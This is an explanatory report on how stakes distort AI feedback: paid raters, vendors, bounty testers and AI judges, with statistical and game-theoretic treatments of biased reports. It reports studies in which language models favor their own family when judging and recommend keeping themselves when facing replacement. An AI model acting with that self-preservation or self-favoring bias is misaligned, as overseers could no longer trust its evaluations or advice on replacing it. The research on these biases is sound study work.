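# Labeling or Excluding Interested Parties in AI Feedback and Evaluation

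## Who is an interested party in AI feedback, and what can be done with their reports?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on judgments of what the models write. Raters compare answers, testers look for dangerous behavior, and language models now grade much of the output. Many of these judges are *interested parties*, sources that gain or lose by what their reports lead others to believe or do. What an interested party stands to gain or lose is its *stake*. An interested party's report may still be accurate, and it may be the only one available, so discarding it is not obviously right.

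### The kinds of report

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, a developer trains a language model to follow instructions. Second, people compare the model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a *reward model*, which can score any answer. Third, the developer adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. The records of which answer each rater chose are called *preference data*. A rater may choose an incorrect answer if the alternative is worse.

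Reward models usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* is σ(r(*y*) − r(*y′*)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, without accounting for why they made them. If a stake in the outcome moves raters from an even split to 60% for one answer, the fitted scores differ by about 0.4, and the language model then learns to write more answers of the favored kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) therefore write in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a recorded preference is "not a direct measurement of output quality".

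An *AI judge* is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of models, often in place of a human rater because it costs far less. A *red-team report* describes a tester's attempts to make a model misbehave, normally including the method and the result. In a *self-assessment*, a model reports on its own behavior, safety, or fitness for some use.

### What the sources stand to gain

Pay is the most ordinary stake a rater can have. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, describes crowdwork platforms that pay independent contractors by the task, and only if the client approves the work. Tech Policy Press names Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, as one that pays by the task. Raters on such terms have a strong reason to guess which answer the client wants, though they have no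 reason of their own to care which one wins. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation (rating and marking up data), Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) found accounts of workers who, under threat of non-payment, suppress their own view and supply what they think the requester wants.

Other raters care about the finished model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with raters who misreport to pull the model toward their own beliefs and goals, which they can have reason to do without being paid. A vendor that rates its own product against a competitor's has a similar but cruder stake, since a good result brings in sales.

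Testers often earn more for larger findings. In the July 2026 terms of its *Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards throughout a set biosafety challenge. Partial successes may earn less, at OpenAI's discretion, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The tester and the company therefore have opposing financial interests in whether a finding counts as universal. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate public program that March in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*. Its own teams sort the submissions, and attacks that hijack a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, raises the possibility that OpenAI keeps the definition narrow to save on payouts, though its writer thinks robust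 systems are a more likely reason for the small number of awards. A lab that publishes a flaw in a competitor's model can benefit without a bounty, because it gains if customers leave the competitor.

The evaluator may also have a stake. Arena ranks AI models by the votes of users who compare anonymous answers, and the large labs cite its rankings when they launch a model. Arena also sells evaluations to those labs, and that business has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). That income is a reason to examine how Arena ranks the labs' models, but it is not evidence that any ranking is wrong.

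An AI model can be an interested party too. It may have to score outputs from its own model family, or advise on whether a newer model should replace it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of extra support for the judge's own family in four open-weight model families. Saying that a model has a stake describes its position in the decision and implies nothing about whether it minds the outcome.

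### Stake, bias, identity and incompetence

*Bias* here means the systematic gap between what a source reports and what it would report without the stake. A source can have a stake without being biased, and sources with the same stake can differ widely in bias. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 23 models the same upgrade decision twice, once telling the model that it was the system in service and once that it was the proposed replacement. The benchmark scores were identical in both versions, and the replacement was slightly better on average. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it *was* the old system and installing the new one when it was the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5% of the time, and the non-reasoning version of Grok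 4 Fast did so 77.7% of the time. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. All of them had the same stake, which was hypothetical and came from a sentence in the prompt, so discounting their recommendations equally because of it would have been badly wrong for some models.

The word "bias" has other senses that cause confusion. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object that work on annotation conflates statistical bias (a rater's distance from the average or from the truth) with prejudice against a group. A rater who belongs to the community that a remark is about may sit far from the average because she understands the remark and the other raters do not. She may have no bias under the definition above. Her demographic group cannot stand in for her stake either. In the research that Fleisig and colleagues survey, race helped to predict disagreement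 over hate speech, but one study found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, predicted it poorly. A rater's stake also depends on the item being rated. An employee of an AI company has a stake in a comparison that involves the company's model, but probably none in a comparison between two models from firms it does not compete with.

Incompetence is a different problem, and averaging over many raters can reduce its effect. Careless raters err in all directions, so their errors tend to cancel out if they are independent and centered on the right answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who are concerned with raters under prolonged strain, point out that averaging does not remove a shift in a common direction, even when the raters work independently. If ten thousand raters each favor the client's model by five points, so does their average, and more data makes that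 wrong answer look more certain.

### Why interested parties are often well informed

The relationship that gives someone a stake in an evaluation often also gives them relevant knowledge. A vendor's engineers know where its product fails. A bounty hunter may be the only person who has seen a particular attack work. Longreads, summarizing a feature by Josh Dzieza in The Verge, describes companies such as Mercor that pay lawyers, scientists and writers to produce the data needed to automate their own professions. Futurism reports that a video editor who rates clips for Mercor told friends, half-jokingly, that she was "training AI to take my job someday". The companies hire these people because they can tell sound work from work that only seems plausible, and they stand to lose by passing that skill on. That stake doesn't by itself show that any of them skews their ratings.

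People with a stake in the outcome don't always know the subject well. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that people with direct experience of a subject judge it more accurately than paid crowdworkers do, and that volunteers often do better than paid workers on specialized material. A rater who is paid only when the client approves her work has a motive to please the client, but she gains no knowledge of the subject from being paid that way. A policy that treats her like the engineer or the lawyer will be too lenient on her or too harsh on them.

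### Four treatments

There are four ways to handle an interested party's report: *exclude* it, *pool* it unmarked with the other reports, *tag* it so that readers can see the party's stake, or *correct* it by estimating the bias and removing that bias. An invented case shows how much the choice matters.

A hospital must choose between two AI assistants, A and B, that draft documents. It has 100 comparisons of the two. Sixty concern appointment letters and come from the hospital's own clerks, who have no stake in the result. They chose A 30 times. The other 40 concern medication notes, which only a clinician can judge, and the only clinicians who took part work for the company that makes A. They chose A 32 times, or 80% of the time.

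If the hospital excludes the clinicians, A ties, winning 30 of 60 comparisons, but the hospital learns nothing about medication notes, where a mistake could injure someone. If it pools all the comparisons, A wins 62 of 100 and looks clearly better, but readers can't tell from the total that the lead came from employees of A's maker.

The hospital adds a field to each report, a *stake tag*, which on the clinicians' reports would read "employed by the maker of A". The purchasing manager sees 50% from the clerks and 80% from the clinicians, with the tag beside the second figure as a reason for caution. The result then depends on the manager, who could disregard the tagged reports and return to a tie, or ignore the tag and return to 62%.

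Correcting for the bias also requires measuring it. Suppose the company's clinicians and some independent ones had earlier judged the same batch of documents, and the company's clinicians had chosen A 20 percentage points more often. Subtracting 20 points from their 80% leaves 60%, or 24 of the 40 comparisons, and A's total becomes 54 of 100. (Better formulas than plain subtraction exist.) The weak point is the assumption that a bias measured on one batch carries over to medication notes. Without the shared batch, there would be nothing to subtract, because the 80% could be explained equally well by A writing better medication notes or by its maker's staff favoring it. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and a larger sample of the same kind does not solve it.

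In practice, reports are often pooled by default. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets open to analysis typically hold the prompt, the answers and the choice, but don't reliably identify the raters. Without identities, nobody can exclude, label or correct a particular rater's reports. Interested parties are sometimes excluded, but not always because of bias. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, which did human data work for Meta's rivals, and Google soon said it would cut ties with the firm. According to Silva, the reported motive was fear that Meta would learn Google's plans and see its data, not concern about slanted ratings.

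### Witnesses and people entitled to a say

The hospital case assumes that there is a right answer, which the clinicians' interest obscures. That is true of only some of the questions raters are asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three jobs a rater might be doing.

On the *extension* model, raters answer as the system's designers would if they had the time, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On the *evidence* model, raters know something the designers do not, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a lyric offensive. On the *authority* model, the raters' choice carries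 weight because of who they are. Coyne likens such raters to a "mini-legislature", a representative or random sample of the public to whom the designers have agreed to hand part of the decision. Coyne would use this model for politically disputed matters, such as whether an assistant should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer.

A stake means something different for a witness than for a member of a mini-legislature. Someone who says whether a dose is correct is a witness. The correct dose does not depend on who profits from the drug, so any effect of the witness's interest on the report is error, and the best way to handle the report is whichever removes the most error while losing the least information. A member of a mini-legislature will have to live with the rule, and how it affects her is part of what the exercise is meant to measure. Excluding her for having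 an interest would leave the decision to the people the rule affects least, and adjusting her vote to remove that interest would mean the vote no longer represented her.

Even so, a person who is entitled to a say can still give an inaccurate report. If a voter exaggerates her view to pull the average further than her share allows, or takes money to vote a certain way, her report is in error because it differs from what she wants. The measurement should include her stake in the outcome, but not a stake in the report itself, such as a fee for giving a particular answer. Similarly, when a study measures opinion in a community, a person's offense at a slur aimed at her is part of what it is measuring, but a crowdworker's guess at the client's opinion distorts the result.

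Under the extension model, the designers' interests directly shape the result, since their view is the target. Coyne accepts this for matters of style, where a company has a fair claim to decide how its product talks. It would be a poor way to decide whether the product is safe, because that is a question of fact and the developer has a stake in the answer. An AI judge also has a stake, and nobody has given it a say in what other models should be like.

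One person can be both witness and voter. A nurse whose work a new assistant will change is a witness on whether a medication note is correct, and she also has a claim to be heard on whether software should draft such notes at all. Her fear for her job might distort her answer to the first question, but it is a legitimate consideration in the second. If the hospital asks her only which assistant is "better", her answer will mix the two judgments, and no later adjustment can separate them. Coyne makes much the same criticism of instructions that ask raters for whatever is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. He recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own way of choosing raters and combining their answers. A stake tag on the nurse's report would then have to record which question she was answering.

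## When is a biased report worth more than no report?

The hospital in the invented case made its clinicians' reports usable by subtracting 20 percentage points, assuming that an earlier batch had measured their bias correctly. We can calculate how wrong that assumption would have to be for exclusion to become the better choice, provided that the source keeps reporting in the same way once the reader starts correcting for its stake. An AI judge probably will unless someone retrains it, but a vendor that has read the scoring rules may change what it reports, and economists have a separate theory for sources that adapt in this way.

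### A source whose bias is fixed

Suppose that a source scores an AI model, and write

report = truth + bias + noise.

The noise varies at random from one report to the next and averages zero. The bias comes from the reporter's stake. The reader doesn't know how large it is in a given report, but knows its average, *m*, and its spread, *s* (the standard deviation). There may be a spread because an employee favors her company's model more on some tasks than on others, or because her bias is constant but the reader is unsure of its size. Both have the same effect on how the reader should interpret a single report.

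The reader corrects the report by subtracting *m*. The remaining error is the noise plus the difference between the bias and its average. If the noise has variance *v*, the corrected report has an error variance of *v* + *s*².

Now let there be two sources, A and B, with independent errors and with error variances V(A) and V(B) after correction. If the reader gives B the weight *w* and A the weight 1 − *w*, the mean squared error of the combined estimate (the average squared distance from the truth) is

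*w*² V(B) + (1 − *w*)² V(A).

The combined estimate's error is smallest when *w* = V(A) / (V(A) + V(B)). Statisticians call this precision weighting, because each source's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one over its error variance. The combined error is then V(A) × V(B) / (V(A) + V(B)), which is always lower than the error of either source alone.

As *s* grows, B's weight shrinks, but it reaches zero only when *s* is infinite. Excluding a source therefore means acting as if its bias could be any size, which people rarely believe. A reader may not know whether a vendor's staff add five points or twenty to their own product's score, but can usually rule out a thousand.

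Suppose source A is disinterested but imprecise, with a noise variance of 4. Source B knows the subject better and has a noise variance of only 1, but its stake adds a bias with a mean of 3 points and a variance of 1. If the reader excludes B, the mean squared error is 4. If the reader averages the two reports without correcting for the stake, it is 3.75. Half of B's mean bias remains, which adds 1.5² = 2.25, and the random parts add (4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.5. If the reader first subtracts 3 from B's report, its error variance is 1 + 1 = 2, half of A's, so B gets two thirds of the weight and the mean squared error falls to 1.33.

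| Treatment of B | Mean squared error, *s* = 1 | Mean squared error, *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude it | 4 | 4 |
| Average it with A, unmarked | 3.75 | 9.75 |
| Give it less weight, but don't shift it | 2.93 | 3.59 |
| Subtract 3, then weight by precision | 1.33 | 3.47 |

In the third row, the reader has seen a stake tag and knows roughly how far B's reports tend to miss, but not in which direction. This reader can only reduce B's weight, here to about 27%, which is still better than excluding B. When the spread is 5, knowing the direction helps very little, because the correction removes only the average bias of 3 points, and the bias routinely varies by more than that.

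With a spread of 1, unmarked pooling beats exclusion only while B's mean bias stays below about 3.16 points, and with a spread of 5 it more than doubles the error.

If no disinterested source exists, the same formulas apply with the reader's prior knowledge in place of A. For example, a hospital with a rough idea of how well an assistant drafts medication notes can treat that idea as a report with a large variance, then work out how much a report from the vendor's clinicians adds to it.

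### When the correction is wrong

These calculations assume that the reader has the right *m* and *s*. If the assumed mean bias is off by *d* points, the error rises by (2/3)² × *d*², because B carries two thirds of the weight. The error reaches 4, the figure for exclusion, when *d* is about 2.45. So a reader who thinks B's mean bias is 3 does better to correct for it than to exclude B if the true figure is between roughly 0.55 and 5.45. For any two such sources, the break-even value of *d*² is V(A) + V(B), which here is 4 + 2 = 6.

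The same sum determines how much data the reader needs to estimate *m*. The reader can estimate it by having A and B score the same items and averaging the differences between their scores. On a single item, the difference has a variance of 6 around the true mean bias, so a correction based on one shared item gives the same mean squared error as excluding B. Four shared items reduce that error to 2, and twenty reduce it to 1.47, close to the 1.33 the reader would get by knowing *m* exactly. These figures assume that B's bias varies independently from item to item and that the shared items resemble the new ones, which was doubtful in the hospital case.

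Underestimating the spread is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the reader believes that *s* is 1 when it is really 5, B gets two thirds of the weight and the error is 12, which is three times the error of exclusion and worse than naive averaging. Believing that *s* is 5 when it is really 1 gives B only 13% of the weight. This wastes much of what B knows, but the error of 3.04 is still lower than if B were left out. A reader who is unsure how variable a bias is should therefore assume a large spread.

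### Many sources with the same stake

Averaging reports does not remove a bias they share, as with the raters who all favored the client's model. Extra reports from sources with the same stake therefore help only up to a point.

If *n* sources like B all work for the same company and share the same bias, the reader still subtracts its mean of 3. Averaging their reports reduces the variance of the noise to 1/*n*, but the shared bias still differs from its mean by the same unknown amount in every report. The mean squared error is therefore *s*² + 1/*n*. With a spread of 1, it is 2 for one source, 1.1 for ten and 1.01 for a hundred, and it never falls below 1. With a spread of 5, it never falls below 25, so a single report from the imprecise but disinterested A is better than any number of reports from these sources.

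The combined error of disinterested sources has no such floor. Five sources like A, each four times as noisy as an employee, have a combined error of 0.8, which is lower than any number of employees can reach, even when the spread is only 1. Combining employees with disinterested sources works well for the same reason. If the reader already has reports from a hundred employees, a hundred more would reduce the error from 1.01 to 1.005, while one report from A would reduce it to 0.81.

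The reader can't detect the problem from how closely the reports agree. Someone who treated the hundred employees' errors as independent would expect a mean squared error of 0.02, about a fiftieth of the true figure, and would find the reports clustered tightly enough to support that belief. AI judges are exposed to the same error if members of a family share the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, because a panel of five judges from one family would repeat one preference five times.

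Reports from people with opposite stakes are more useful. Suppose an employee of the model's maker has a mean bias of +3, an employee of a competitor has a mean bias of −3, and each has a bias spread of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The plain average of their scores has a mean squared error of 1 without any correction. But the biases cancel fully only when they are equal in size. If the competitor's employee has a mean bias of only −1, the plain average is 1 point too high in expectation and the mean squared error doubles to 2.

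### A source that adapts

So far B has reported in the same way regardless of how the reader used its reports. Now suppose B wants the reader's estimate to be 3 points above the truth, and the reader announces a policy of subtracting 3. B can respond by reporting 6 points above the truth, which leaves the corrected estimate 3 points too high, unless the scale doesn't go high enough for B to do this.

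In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a reader can learn from a biased source. They modeled *cheap talk*, meaning that the source faces no direct penalty for anything it says and the reader can't check it. The model doesn't cover trading, because a trader who moves a market price risks money.

The version that teachers use most can be put in terms of an AI tester. An outside tester finds out how dangerous a model is, measured as a number *t* from 0 to 1. The developer knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The tester sends a message, and the developer then chooses how strict to make the safeguards, *y*. The developer wants *y* to equal *t*, and loses (*y* − *t*)² if it doesn't. The tester wants slightly stricter safeguards, at *t* + β, and loses (*y* − *t* − β)². Both sides know β. Economists call β the sender's bias, but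 in this report's terms it describes the tester's stake, because it measures what the tester wants from the decision.

Honest reporting of *t* can't last, because if the developer believed every number it received, the tester would report *t* + β and get exactly the safeguards it wanted. A lecture in a 2025 game theory course from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to an adviser who always wants lower interest rates but, instead of admitting it, says that inflation isn't really a problem. Because the developer knows the tester has this incentive, it stops taking the numbers at face value.

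Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the tester says only whether the danger is "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *c*. The developer's best response to "low" is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and its best response to "high" is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The tester will use the words as intended only if it is indifferent between them when the danger is exactly *c*. This requires its preferred strictness, *c* + β, to lie halfway between the developer's two choices, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2β. With β = 0.05, the line falls at 0.4 rather than 0.5. "High" has to cover the wider range so that exaggerating a danger just below the line would overshoot the tester's preferred strictness by more than "low" falls short of it.

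The same reasoning extends to more messages. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4β, and the ranges together must fill the scale from 0 to 1. According to the lecture, *k* different messages are therefore possible only if β is less than 1 / (2*k*(*k* − 1)). The limit is 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three, and 1/24, or about 0.042, for four. A β of 0.05 therefore allows at most three messages. Their ranges have lengths of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, with cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. The developer sets the safeguards at 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15, depending on the message. If β is 1/4 or more, the messages convey no information, and the developer sets the safeguards at 1/2 regardless of the message.

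The words don't matter in such an arrangement. Dean (2017) remarks in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, that the sender could use the names of football teams instead. A score of 9 out of 10 from a source with a known stake may mean only that the product is somewhere in the upper half.

With three messages, the developer's mean squared error is about 0.016, against 0.083 if it heard nothing, so the tester's report removes around four fifths of the error despite the tester's stake. The developer could do much better by committing in advance to adopt whatever strictness the tester recommends. It would then always be 0.05 too strict, for a squared error of only 0.0025. But a developer that is free to reconsider will subtract 0.05 from an honest recommendation, and a tester who expects this will exaggerate. Even at β = 1/4, where the tester's messages are useless, letting the tester decide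 would leave an error of 0.0625, still below 0.083.

In the fixed case, the bias shifted the reader's estimate. Here the developer allows for the tester's motive, so its choices are right on average, but the report gives it less detail. The tester is also worse off for the lost detail. It fails to make the safeguards stricter on average, and before learning *t*, it would prefer an arrangement with more messages to one with fewer.

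### How far the cheap-talk result reaches

The main theorem is sound. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct proof. But the theorem describes outcomes in which each side correctly anticipates the other, and it allows several. In one, the source sends reports unrelated to what it knows and the reader ignores them, which can happen even if the two want exactly the same thing.

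Real readers may not anticipate bias correctly. In the lecture *Modeling Strategic Communication*, Crawford (2017) contrasts the theory with experiments in which people play a game for the first time. Most of them seem to reason only one to three steps ahead, and a smaller body of evidence suggests that when messages have literal meanings, people start by assuming that a message is true. In a model based on such reasoning, a message can sway its reader even when the two sides' interests are directly opposed and the reader ought to ignore it. Cheap-talk theory may therefore understate both how much interested parties reveal and how often they mislead people.

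The assumption of a small, steady β also fits some stakes better than others. A tester who wants slightly stricter safeguards doesn't want the strictest possible safeguards for every model, which is why its messages are informative. Many commercial stakes are different, because a vendor wants the highest score it can get whether its product is good or bad. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007), a survey of the theory, shows that cheap talk then fails completely, because if every type of source prefers the same response, all of them will send whichever message produces it. In Sobel's example, every job applicant would claim to be a good worker, so the claim carries no information.

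One way to get useful information from a biased source is to ask it for a ranking. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a source can credibly say that one quantity is larger than another, although nobody would believe its statement about the size of either. If a hospital asks a vendor how well its assistant drafts appointment letters and medication notes, the vendor will praise both. If the hospital asks which of the two the assistant does better, the vendor can't favor one without ranking the other lower. The result requires, among other conditions, that the two quantities look alike to the reader beforehand and that the source cares about each separately. A vendor that earns far more from medication notes than from letters would not meet these conditions.

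A reader can also consult two informed sources at once. Sobel explains that both may report honestly if the reader responds to any disagreement with a choice that neither wants. This works only if their biases are small compared with the reader's range of choices.

### Evidence that the reader can check

A source that hands over a transcript, a working attack or a signed test result is providing evidence rather than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides theories of direct communication into two main groups, those in which a source can say anything and those in which it can withhold information but not lie. The distinction matters in AI evaluation because a tester can often prove that an attack works by running it.

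When sources can't lie, a skeptical reader can force them to disclose. Suppose a safety test has four equally likely grades, from 1 (worst) to 4, and every vendor has taken it. A vendor may show or withhold its grade but can't forge one. If the hospital treats silence as average, it values a silent vendor at 2.5, so vendors with a 3 or a 4 show their grades. Only vendors with a 1 or a 2 are now silent, so the hospital should value silence at 1.5, which gives those with a 2 a reason to show their grades too. Only vendors with a 1 then stay silent, so the hospital learns every vendor's grade even though the vendors still have a stake in the result.

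A reader needs to know a lot to learn from a biased report, starting with which way the source's interest runs. Suppose a file of test results on a model has some results missing. If the file comes from the model's maker, the missing results are probably bad, and if it comes from a competitor, they are probably good. A reader who doesn't know the source can't tell which. A label stating the source's stake therefore helps readers interpret what a report leaves out, even when every statement in the report is true.

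The reader must also know that the evidence exists. If only half the vendors in the example had taken the test, and the rest couldn't prove that they hadn't, a vendor with a 1 or a 2 could hide among those with no grade. A hospital that reasoned correctly would value a silent vendor at about 2.17, so a vendor with a 2 would gain nothing by disclosing its grade. Full disclosure also depends on the source and reader sharing a single ranking of quality, as Sobel notes. If some hospitals want an assistant that refuses doubtful requests and others want one that seldom refuses, a vendor's silence about its refusal rate has no obvious worst interpretation.

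In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1985; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 1986), Milgrom and Roberts tested the common belief that rival parties with checkable evidence will together reveal everything relevant. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the reader reasons well and knows both the subject and the parties' preferences, as in the hospital's first test, but that it isn't generally enough to make up for a lack of that knowledge or skill.

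Biased reports can be enough to inform even a naive reader when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose the makers of assistants A and B both have full evidence about the two products, and the hospital believes whatever it sees. If the hospital's current impression is too favorable to one product, the other product's maker has a document that would correct it and a reason to produce that document. The hospital ends up with an accurate comparison without having thought about anyone's motives. Unlike the two employees whose biases had to be equal and opposite, the makers can have stakes of different sizes, as long as each stake is large enough to make disclosure worth the trouble.

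Milgrom and Roberts find that competition among interested parties can also help an unsophisticated reader who is trying to serve those parties. Any fact that would improve the decision for the parties as a group must benefit at least one of them, and that party has a reason to reveal it.

They conclude that in other settings, good decisions require both competition and a skeptical reader. For example, the two vendors disagree about which assistant the hospital should buy, but both want it to buy one. If neither product is safe for medication notes, a vendor that publishes the other's failures also draws attention to the same fault in its own product, so both may prefer to say nothing. A hospital that takes the evidence at face value will then choose between two unsafe products, whereas a skeptical one would notice that neither vendor had shown results on medication notes and ask for them.

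Adding more vendors wouldn't necessarily help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which sources reveal less when there are more of them, or when the reader has better outside information, and the reader can end up worse off. The hospital has more to gain from a source that profits from finding faults in any of the products, such as a tester on a bounty, because that source's interest opposes the one the vendors share.

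## What do financial and prediction markets show about traders with a stake?

A source can engage in cheap talk without spending money, but a trader who wants to push up the price of an asset has to buy some of it. Some market participants also depend for their income on allowing for other people's motives. A *market maker* offers to trade with anyone, buying at one price, the *bid*, and selling at a higher one, the *ask*. It loses money whenever a customer knows something that it doesn't, so before it quotes a price it has to work out what it would learn about the asset from an order.

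### Pricing an order from someone who may know more

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market maker that can't tell which traders are informed and that breaks even on average because it has competitors. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth 0 or 1. One customer in five knows which. The other four trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell.

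If the asset is worth 1, the next customer buys with probability 0.6, because all of the informed fifth of customers buy and so do half of the rest. If it is worth 0, that probability is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a purchase therefore raises the probability that the asset is worth 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.60. The market maker sets its ask at 0.60, so the price already includes the information that the purchase reveals. The same reasoning gives a bid of 0.40. At these prices the market maker loses 0.40 to each informed buyer and gains an average of 0.10 from each uninformed one, and it breaks even on average because uninformed buyers are four times as common.

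If the second customer also buys, the estimate rises to 0.69, and a third purchase raises it to 0.77. Glosten and Milgrom show that raising the share of informed traders from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the gap between bid and ask. With the larger share, it also takes only about a quarter as many trades for the price to reflect nearly all of their information.

This market maker pools orders without marking which come from informed traders. Its prices are still right on average because it knows what share of its customers is informed and discounts every order accordingly. A developer that fits a reward model to preference data that doesn't mark which raters have a stake does not make this adjustment.

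Now suppose each customer is tagged as informed or uninformed. The market maker quotes uninformed customers 0.50 for both buying and selling, so they no longer pay for the risk that they might know something. It quotes informed customers an ask of 1 and a bid of 0. They can't profit at those prices, so they will stay away if trading takes any effort, and the price will remain at 0.50 because only uninformed customers still trade.

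Something similar can happen without tags. If there are too many informed traders, the gap between bid and ask becomes so wide that the others stop trading. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, where the uninformed buy less as the price rises, a market with 30% insiders can have no ask price at which the market maker breaks even. A market that closes this way stays closed until the information comes out by some means other than trading.

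### How much one trader's orders reveal

In that model everybody trades one unit at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, let a single insider choose the size of her order. She knows that an asset is worth *v*. Everyone else knows only that *v* follows a normal distribution with mean *p*₀ and variance Σ. Other people's orders add up to a random amount *u*, with mean zero and variance σ². The market maker sees the total order, *y* = *x* + *u*, without knowing which part of it, *x*, came from the insider. It sets the price

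*p* = *p*₀ + λ*y*,

where λ, the *price impact*, is the amount by which each extra share moves the price.

The insider's own order raises the price she pays. Her expected profit is *x*(*v* − *p*₀ − λ*x*), which is largest at *x* = (*v* − *p*₀) / 2λ. She therefore buys β = 1/(2λ) shares for each dollar the asset is underpriced.

The market maker wants a price equal to the asset's expected value given the total order. With normal distributions, λ must then be the covariance of *v* and *y* divided by the variance of *y*:

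λ = βΣ / (β²Σ + σ²).

Putting λ = 1/(2β) into this equation gives β²Σ = σ², and so β = σ/√Σ and λ = √Σ/(2σ).

The insider's order has variance β²Σ, so she makes it exactly as variable as everyone else's orders combined. Half of the variance in the total order then comes from her information, and seeing the total reduces the variance of *v* from Σ to Σ/2. In this sense, one round of trading reveals half of what she knows.

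Suppose the asset's expected value is $50, with a standard deviation of $10, and the other orders have a standard deviation of 100 shares. Then β is 10 shares per dollar and λ is 5 cents per share. An insider who knows that the asset is worth $60 buys 100 shares. On average, the price rises to $55 and she makes $500. If the standard deviation of the other orders doubles, she buys twice as many shares and makes twice the profit, but the price is no less accurate. Kyle notes that this would change if the insider disliked risk. When trading is continuous, she trades on her information gradually, and the price reflects all of it by the end.

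### When insiders must disclose their trades

The insider profits because the other orders hide hers. Some regulations partly remove this cover by making insiders publish their trades afterward. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) added such a rule to a multi-round version of Kyle's model.

If the insider in the example bought 100 shares and then disclosed it, anyone could divide by ten and learn that the asset was worth $60, leaving her nothing to gain in the next round. But if everyone trusted that calculation, she could sell first, let the disclosure push the price down, and then buy a large amount cheaply. She therefore adds a random amount to her order, so that the disclosed figure only roughly indicates what she knows, and this sometimes means trading against her own information.

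With two rounds of trading, and other people's orders equally variable in each, half of the variance in the insider's first order is random noise. The first price removes 25% of the uncertainty about the asset's value, compared with 31% if she doesn't have to disclose. Publishing her trade then raises the share removed to 50%. By the end of the second round, the market has removed 75% of the uncertainty with disclosure and 65% without it, and the insider's expected profit is about 19% lower with disclosure. Huddart and colleagues report that, in general, disclosure speeds up price discovery and lowers insider profits.

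A tester or vendor that reports repeatedly under its own name may likewise make each report less revealing, and readers can still end up better informed. Unlike a stake tag, the disclosure rule reveals only what the insider did, because everyone in this model already knows who she is and what she wants.

### Traders who want the price to move

Kyle's insider doesn't want anyone to learn from her orders, because she profits from the gap between the price and the true value. A *manipulator* wants the price to lead people to a particular conclusion, whether or not it is correct. For example, an employee of an AI company might bet that its model will pass an independent safety test in order to influence a hospital that is watching the odds. Interested parties in AI evaluation resemble the manipulator much more than the insider.

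Suppose the first example also includes manipulators, who always buy. They make up 20% of customers, another 20% are informed, and the remaining 60% are uninformed and buy or sell at random.

| What the market maker knows | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about manipulators; assumes 20% informed and 80% random | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The share of manipulators and which way they push | 0.375 | 0.583 |
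| Which customers are manipulators (quotes to everyone else) | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In the first row, manipulators raise purchases to 60% of all orders, and the average price rises to 0.52. In the second, the market maker treats a purchase as weaker evidence than a sale, which brings the average back to 0.50 without identifying any manipulators. In the third, it sells to tagged manipulators at 0.50, learning nothing from their purchases, and can give full weight to a purchase by anyone else. Unlike in the earlier case, tagging here does not discourage anyone who has information.

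Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. She has a target price, and her loss grows with the square of the distance between that target and the actual price. The other traders are unsure what her target is. Hanson and Oprea found that the average target these traders expect has no effect on prices, because they allow for any push they can predict (see the table's second row).

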